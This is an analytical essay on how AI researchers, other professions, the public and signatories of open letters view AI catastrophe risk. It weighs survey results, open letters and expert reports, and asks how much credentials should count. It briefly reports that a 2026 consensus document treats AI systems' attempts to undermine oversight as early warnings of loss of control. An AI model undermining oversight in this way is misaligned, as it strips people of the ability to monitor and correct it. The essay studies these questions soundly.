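*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, gives the clearest sign of learning. In March 2026, Soares gave a short talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered a survey both before and after the event.

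Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who have just listened to a confident speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody checked whether the newcomers still felt the same a month later. The increase shows that an hour's talk can persuade a willing audience, but a good speaker could probably do that with a bad argument too.

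The answers from before the event fit selection better than the idea that study usually makes people more worried. If study had that effect, people who already knew the subject well should have started with higher estimates than people who knew little. Kestin and Soares found that the well-informed group's estimates were not noticeably higher.

However, people who know more about the arguments might still be more worried in the general population, even though this was not true among the attendees. Someone who knows little about AI risk and isn't worried has little reason to spend an evening on a book with that title, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most.

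### Different starting points

Selection and learning may also depend on the assumptions people already hold. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. The concerned participants also started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals disappeared. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly breaks the dispute down into different premises about definitions, facts, causes and morality.

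The two groups in the 2023 project agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

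If these starting points matter as much as they seem to, selection and learning will be hard to separate even in a well-designed study. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments and expects rapid change is more likely both to be convinced by the case for AI risk on first reading and to pursue a career in AI safety. That person will truthfully report having learned about the risk from the arguments, while a colleague with different assumptions reads them and returns to other work.

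## Views outside the AI safety community: other professions, other countries and the public

Many people outside the AI safety community think AI could cause a catastrophe, but only 3.4% of AI researchers in a 2024 survey named this as their main worry. In another 2024 survey, 56% of AI experts in the United States and about 60% of the public were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Neither group had to say which harms it wanted regulation to prevent.

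### What it means to share the concern

Being concerned about an AI catastrophe can mean thinking it too likely to ignore, ranking it above AI's other harms, or wanting governments to act on it. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. An engineer who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. A lawyer may want strict rules because of deepfakes and find talk of extinction absurd. An economist who puts the risk at 10% may oppose regulation because they expect it to give less careful countries the lead.

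AI Impacts' surveys and the biosecurity specialists' forecasts clearly show that concern about the probability of these risks extends beyond people who work on AI safety. It is less clear whether people in other professions agree.

### Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers

The best comparison of professions comes from the LEAP forecasting panel, which began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of professions on every forecast about the pace of AI progress in the panel's first three waves. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. The institute concluded that the professions largely predict similar futures, contrary to the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are optimistic.

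With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results even if the professions had identical views:

0.05 × 408 ≈ 20

The actual number is about 50% higher. A few unusual respondents could account for the excess, because the same people answered many related questions. But comparisons between groups of about 70 people often miss gaps smaller than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). The result is good evidence against a large split between professions, but not against a small one.

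The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. Only 20 of the 76 people in industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry forecasts are weak evidence of views at the companies building the most advanced AI. The policy researchers came from organisations close to the AI safety community, such as GovAI, and from organisations critical of its priorities, such as the AI Now Institute.

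A bigger limitation is that these forecasts covered subjects like electricity use, drug discovery and mathematics, not catastrophe. People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how dangerous it will be, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did.

LEAP's ninth wave, in 2026, covered catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary combines all the experts. Their median of 5% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 could hide a large difference between economists and the other experts. Economists made up 60 of the 277 experts in the second wave. If the ninth wave had the same mix, every economist could have answered below 1% and the median would still be 5%, as long as about 64% of the other experts answered 5% or more.

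LEAP is not entirely independent of the AI safety community either, since Murphy and colleagues list the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy as one of its two funders. Surveys by organisers without such ties are therefore a useful check.

### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

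Michael and colleagues asked whether an AI system's decisions could plausibly lead to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" before 2100. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. On every question, fewer than 20% of respondents called it ill-posed, felt too poorly informed to answer or preferred not to say, so at least 29% of all respondents agreed at least weakly (0.8 × 36%).

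This result is hard to compare with a probability because "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another. A nuclear war might leave billions of survivors, so the question covers disasters that fall well short of extinction. But some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose its training data and where to use it.

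The sample was also far from representative. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than other respondents to find such a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that AI's existing harms to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about how well people will manage future technology. If so, worries about present harms and about catastrophe can reinforce each other, although public debate often treats them as competing concerns.

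Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts' surveys leave out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Adding researchers from those conferences would give a fairer picture of the profession, but it wouldn't obviously lower the estimates of extreme risk.

### What researchers worry about most

Extreme risks look much less prominent when researchers can name only one worry. In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies (4.3%). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. These are the four most common categories and the five closest to the concerns of the AI safety community:

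| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The "existential risk" category came 16th, at 3.4%, but the share of researchers who worry most about something the AI safety community works on is probably higher. One answer under "disempowerment" described humans gradually losing power as AI becomes more capable, which could be an existential catastrophe if severe and permanent. The last five categories add up to 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one of them. Some people who named malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered epidemics.

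Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because respondents who named a different main worry may still be concerned about existential risk. Only 8.8% of respondents to the same survey named misinformation as their main worry, but Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% included it when they could select several harms from a list.

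The low ranking is still informative when set beside AI Impacts' results. On the undated question about AI advances, 47% of researchers put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Suppose this is true of the people O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, and 12% of them worry most about a related problem. Then roughly three-quarters of those who see a risk that large worry more about something else:

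(47 − 12) / 47 ≈ 74%

That is odd, because a 10% chance of extinction would be far worse than almost anything else on the list. Some researchers may have been thinking only of today's AI, or of problems they could do something about. Others may have given AI Impacts a number they don't really believe or act on. The two surveys also reached different people and had low response rates, so the comparison is rough. It gives some support to the suspicion that researchers hold many of these probabilities loosely, but it can't show that the probabilities are too high.

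O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. Unlike a questionnaire about extinction, an open question shows what people bring up without prompting. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs to know how likely people think it is, and an open question doesn't measure that.

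Organisers outside the AI safety community may not be neutral either. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, call their result a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. They recommend that policymakers work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. A ranking of worries can't justify that recommendation, because a risk can be serious even if few people rank it first.

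O'Donovan and colleagues found that few respondents worried most about existential risk or alignment, even among the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable. The share was 5% in this group and 1% among those who did not think AGI inevitable.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, found a similar emphasis on present harms. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about 20% of them students, and let them choose which topics to answer questions about. In the ethics and safety section, 75% counted misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The published summary gives no figure for extinction or loss of control.

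Probably only about 160 people answered that part, since almost all of its percentages are multiples of 1/160. People who chose to answer questions about ethics and safety may also care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the AAAI survey's finding that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This might explain why some researchers don't worry about more powerful systems, but the result concerns only one route to AGI and predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

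### Support for regulation

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put the same questions to experts and the public (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 experts who lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences, including some on ethics and policy. It also surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and weighted the results to represent the population.

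McClain and colleagues found that majorities of both experts and the public were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In addition, 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Experts at universities were more likely than those at private companies to have little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly (60% compared with 39%).

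Of those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety, 61% supported regulation as a way to make AI safer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of researchers wanted the people who create AI systems held responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

These answers show broad support for rules, but not which risks people want the rules to address. Someone who fears fake videos and someone who fears an AI takeover can both say the government is doing too little but want different laws. The first might want labels on AI-generated content, and the second might want limits on training powerful models. McClain and colleagues asked about concerns such as inaccurate information, impersonation, bias and job loss, but did not include extinction.

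Majorities of both groups also wanted more control over AI in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public). The question was about whether people can choose how AI affects them personally, which is different from the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. For example, an employer could require someone to use an AI system that its developer can still switch off at any time.

In a 2026 survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is better evidence of support for action against extreme risks, because stopping work on future systems would do little about the fake videos that existing ones can already make, though someone might also support a pause to protect jobs.

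In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These forecasts don't measure support for a restriction, because a forecaster who opposed one could have given the same answer.

### Other countries

Most of this evidence comes from North America and Europe. McClain and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States, and 53% of AAAI's respondents were in North America. O'Donovan and colleagues reached researchers in 92 countries, but only in English. About 65% of those who named a country were from the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union.

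In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China, or roughly 300 people. That would be enough for a useful estimate, but the researchers don't report these respondents' worries separately. Michael and colleagues had only about ten respondents from China.

The main hint about opinion in Asia comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers who had studied there gave higher estimates of the risk than researchers overall. This counts against the idea that only Western researchers take the risk seriously. But "Asia" covers very different countries, and many people who studied there now work elsewhere, so the figure can't be used as a measure of opinion in China.

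### Experts and the public

The public is more worried about AI than experts are, but expects AI to achieve less. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. In LEAP's first three waves, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of cases. In the ninth wave, the public considered a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 much less likely than experts did.

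One explanation is that the public sees less benefit in AI. Only 24% of American adults thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 76% of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, but fewer than 1% of researchers said the same. 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

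The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both most often selected disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. In McClain and colleagues' surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. They differed on job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts.

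High public concern about AI is not evidence that the public expects a catastrophe. Someone who worries about losing their job to AI and expects nothing good from it will say they are more concerned than excited, even if they have never thought about extinction.

Researchers who worry about AI can also be optimistic about it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public (21%). Researchers like these could sincerely support both faster development and more work on safety.

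### Who has answered which question

The table gives the closest available answer for each group. "No usable figure" means that these surveys don't report the group's answer separately.

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | | |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% gave at least 10% |
| Language researchers, 2022 (Michael and colleagues) | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
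| Mixed AI experts, 2026 (LEAP) | Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 5% |
| Mixed AI experts and the public, 2026 (LEAP) | Chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Medians 62% and 35% |
| **Ranking** | | |
| AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
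| Respondents to the AAAI survey | Most pressing ethical challenges | 75% misinformation, no figure for extinction |
| **Policy** | | |
| US AI experts and the US public, 2024 (McClain and colleagues) | Is too little or too much regulation the greater concern? | 56% and about 60% said too little |
| **Missing groups** | | |
| Economists | Chance of an AI catastrophe | No usable figure (LEAP combines them with other experts) |
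| Researchers in China | Any question about extreme risk | No usable figure |
| Cybersecurity specialists and corporate risk managers | Any question about extreme risk | No usable figure |

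## Open letters and scientific reports: what a signature shows

A signature on an open letter shows that someone was willing to back a text in public, but it seldom shows how likely they think a catastrophe is. In May 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." Open letters are good evidence that people in many professions and countries will sign warnings about AI, but they are a poor guide to how many experts expect a catastrophe, partly because the same few people organised or signed many of them.

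### What signatories agree to

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Schneier signed, is one sentence long. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", and it names pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers to whole societies. The statement contains no probability or date.

Even someone with a low estimate can sign it sincerely, because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average:

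0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

At 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is still 8 million, slightly more than the official death toll of COVID-19. Someone could reasonably call either a global priority if they also think something can be done about it. A person who puts the risk at 50% but thinks nothing will help has less reason to sign.

Schneier had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and later wrote that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His case is probably unusual, but the organisers chose a short text to make it easier for people to voice concern about severe risks. A longer statement would have shown more about each signatory's views, but fewer people would have agreed with all of it.

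The pause letter of March 2023 was longer and more specific. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

People signed even this specific letter without agreeing with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), sent 143 emails asking early signatories for their reasons and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Many wanted to slow a race between companies or get regulators' attention,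 and their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power.

One signatory, James Koppel, was extremely worried about existential risk, but he argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. A person can therefore support a drastic measure without thinking extinction is likely.

These 37 people are a small, self-selected sample, but the letter's organiser gave a similar account. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and most signatories first saw it when asked to sign. People maliciously added some false names to the early list. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories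 of its own statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

### Later calls for government action

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit worldwide. Two nonprofits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, led the campaign. They deliberately endorsed no particular red lines, and their examples range from letting AI launch nuclear weapons to using it for mass surveillance, so someone concerned about only one of these could sign.

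The Future of Life Institute's more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared a month later, on 22 October 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

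The call's signatories differ on what they have asked for. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Extinction appears only in an introductory note to the call, alongside lost jobs and lost freedoms.

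The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current, unregulated development of AI, but people can oppose unregulated development without opposing a race.

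In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts addressed a narrower danger in the Rome Declaration, calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations (Mia Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). A person could support such a treaty without expecting AI to escape human control, since even a faulty warning system would be dangerous.

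### Biologists' commitments

In March 2024 more than 90 scientists, many of whom use AI to design proteins, signed voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also wrote that the benefits of current AI for protein design far outweigh the potential for harm.

Unlike the other signatories, these scientists accepted a restriction on their own work. That is better evidence that they take misuse seriously than asking others to act would be, although the restriction is a small burden for most of them. Their acceptance is not evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

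Two prominent biologists, Jennifer Doudna and George Church, signed the call for red lines, which lists engineered pandemics among AI's risks. It also lists disinformation and mass unemployment, so their signatures don't show how worried they are about pandemics in particular.

### Chinese scientists and officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Bengio and Russell started them in October 2023 with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At the third meeting, in Venice in 2024, participants agreed that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

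Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration produced at the fifth meeting. Its signatories expect that within a year, people with little technical skill and no government help will gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They think biological misuse will follow soon after, and treat loss of control as a later challenge. The cyberattack forecast is unusual for a joint statement because readers can roughly check it by mid-2027.

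The list of participants in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and he then signed the London one. So at least some of China's most senior computer scientists have repeatedly warned about losing control of AI. Their signatures can't replace the missing survey data on Chinese researchers, because the organisers invite people who are willing to discuss the subject.

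Chinese officials have also begun to mention loss of control over AI. Xi Jinping made his first known reference to it in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* warns that he may not have meant the same thing by the term as Western safety researchers do. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's top theory journal implied a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. Since the party controls the journal, the essay is better evidence of what officials consider acceptable to say than of what Chinese scientists believe.

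The main texts differ mostly in what they ask for:

| Text | Organiser | What signatories support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six months or more without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Making extinction risk a global priority |
| Protein design commitments, March 2024 | Scientists in the field | Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders |
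| Venice statement, 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Global governance of AI risks |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety | An international agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence |
| London Declaration, 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the University of Oxford | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |
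| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Nobel laureates' assembly | A treaty on AI in nuclear weapons operations |

### Who signed

Two of the lists give enough detail to sort signatories by their main job. The first column covers the first 50 names on the May 2023 statement, and the second covers the 65 individuals profiled by the red lines campaign. A few people, such as lawyers who study AI, could fit in more than one row.

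| Main job | *Statement on AI Risk* | Call for red lines |
|---|---|---|
| At a company that develops AI | 20 (40%) | 5 (8%) |
| Other work mainly on AI, including safety and governance | 18 (36%) | 26 (40%) |
| Work mainly outside AI | 12 (24%) | 34 (52%) |

Among the first 50 people listed on the May 2023 statement, only Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has a job title that is plainly about AI safety. Titles understate the number, since Bengio and Russell also work mainly on safety. Judged by their jobs, most of the 50 worked in AI but outside the AI safety community. Twelve worked outside AI altogether, including a climate scientist, a specialist in strategic weapons and a professor of constitutional law.

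The call for red lines drew more widely from outside AI, but mainly from politics. About 19 of the 34 signatories from outside AI are current or former politicians, officials or diplomats. Six are natural scientists and three are economists. The political signatories can judge whether a treaty is feasible, but most have no special knowledge of whether AI could escape human control.

Neither list is a random sample, because organisers tend to put famous people first. Thirteen people appear on both lists. The four founders of the dialogues all signed the call for red lines and helped produce the two expert reports below. Adding up the signatures on different texts would therefore count some people several times.

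### Two expert reports

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reviews the evidence for policymakers. Governments and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, who commented on a draft. The panel's published list includes China but not the United States. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio as chair, decided what to change. Several of them work at organisations focused on AI safety or governance, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research.

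The senior advisers hold a wider range of views. They include Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer AI Impacts' survey, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the May 2023 statement. Being named as a contributor commits a person to very little, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including the chair.

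The report gives more detail than a letter about where experts disagree. On biological risk, Bengio and colleagues treat it as established that AI can give detailed information relevant to making weapons, and that it matches or beats experts on many written tests. They describe "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the risk. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures would still stop most novices, while others think AI already makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

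In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. This precaution doesn't show that the models would have helped. The scientific report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require. They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, because they believe AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think the scenarios are likely enough to deserve attention, and some consider human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to act against people's intentions,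 and where people will deploy it. They do not estimate how likely loss of control is or how many experts hold each view.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026) has a narrower purpose, limiting the agreement to technical research and leaving out policy. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The writers circulated a draft, discussed it at a conference in May and revised it several times.

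Some of the wording is more alarming than the February report's. Casper and Mindermann write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", though "may be possible" could fit almost any probability. They also describe attempts by AI systems to undermine oversight as early warnings of loss of control. But contributors were agreeing on what to study, and someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely could still want better studies of whether AI helps attackers.

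The consensus is not an independent check on the February report. The writers drew on that report, and Casper and Mindermann had worked on it. The consensus's steering committee included Bengio, who had chaired the report, and Russell, Yao and Zhang, who had been senior advisers to it.

### Opposing statements

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the May 2023 statement. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, a British professional body for computing, which described AI as a force for good rather than an existential threat. As with the letters it opposed, a signature on this one doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might sign both the BCS letter and the May statement, reasoning that AI will very probably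 turn out well and that a 1% risk of extinction still deserves attention.

Other critics object more to the choice of subject than to the probability. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), whom Schneier quotes, argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should get more weight, because existing AI already causes harm and can strengthen oppressive governments and unscrupulous companies.

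In the same article, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which Narayanan co-writes, they ask why anyone would single out extinction while a pandemic continues and nuclear war is an imminent threat. They also warn that rules against future rogue AI could entrench the companies whose leaders signed the statement.

Their argument about timing is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. A distant danger can also be urgent if preventing it takes decades. But their concern about who controls AI doesn't depend on timing, and many people who fear extinction share it. Most of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

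### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics make the stronger claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection to the pause letter in March 2023. They wanted regulation to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are not mutually exclusive.

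Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from its immediate harms, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

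This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. But Hoes and Gilardi measured how members of the public felt just after reading a few headlines. Critics are often more concerned about legislators, journalists and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose even if they care about both.

The two expert reports differ in their coverage of present harms. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They say their report is meant to complement other work on these subjects, including that of a United Nations panel. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, lists sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health among its research priorities, alongside biological weapons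 and loss of control.

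## When a credential, a track record or a membership should change the weight of a view

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio now warn of an AI catastrophe, while LeCun considers the risk negligible. A credential can't settle a question on which its holders disagree this much. An expert's estimate is evidence about the risk only if the expert would probably have given a different estimate if the facts were different. By that standard, expert opinion is a good reason not to be nearly certain that the risk is negligible, but a poor guide to whether the risk is 3% or 20%.

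### The argument from expert opinion

People who cite expert surveys as evidence about the risk itself, rather than about what experts believe, rely on an argument like this:

1. The respondents know the relevant field.
2. Knowing that field makes people better at estimating the chance of this outcome.
3. Their estimates are not the result of selection, self-interest or copying.
4. They agree enough for one figure to represent them.
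5. So their estimate should move ours.

Each premise can be partly true, in which case the estimate should move ours a little. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests, biases and track records.

### Which field is relevant

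Climate science has specialists who study the whole question of how the climate will change. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argues that AI risk has no such field. AI researchers may be the best available choice, but their job is to make progress on particular problems, not to forecast what AI will do to the world. Several fields are relevant to part of the question:

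| Field | What it helps to judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI models | What AI will soon be able to do | How governments, companies and attackers will respond |
| AI safety research | How AI systems might fail and which safeguards work | How far the harm would spread |
| Virology | Which laboratory steps are hard | How many people would attempt an attack |
| Risk analysis | How to combine the chances of several failures | What numbers to start from when nothing similar has happened |
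| Forecasting | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | Technical facts, and events without precedent |

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI depends partly on whether advanced AI is feasible and how hard it is to align, and machine learning researchers have relevant knowledge of both. But Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure. That depends at least as much on politics, economics and emergency planning as on machine learning, so the usual credentials in this debate should add little weight to a view on it.

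Field argues that AI researchers are not automatically experts on AI safety, just as software developers are not automatically experts on cybersecurity, a comparison Field takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The few safety researchers in Field's survey were, in turn, slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than their colleagues.

Goldman defines expertise in two senses. In the strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can work out the answers to new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent people in the field think of them. Many safety researchers are clearly experts on AI catastrophe in the weaker sense, but the dispute is over whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense.

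### Whether knowledge improves the estimate

The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices. AI experts pass this test to some extent on the speed of AI progress, which they underestimated less than the public did. But superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices more accurately than virologists did. Nobody knows who is better at estimating the chance of catastrophe.

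Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In his example, most people in 2001 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Novices can therefore check whether astronomers' past predictions came true and, if they did, trust their new ones.

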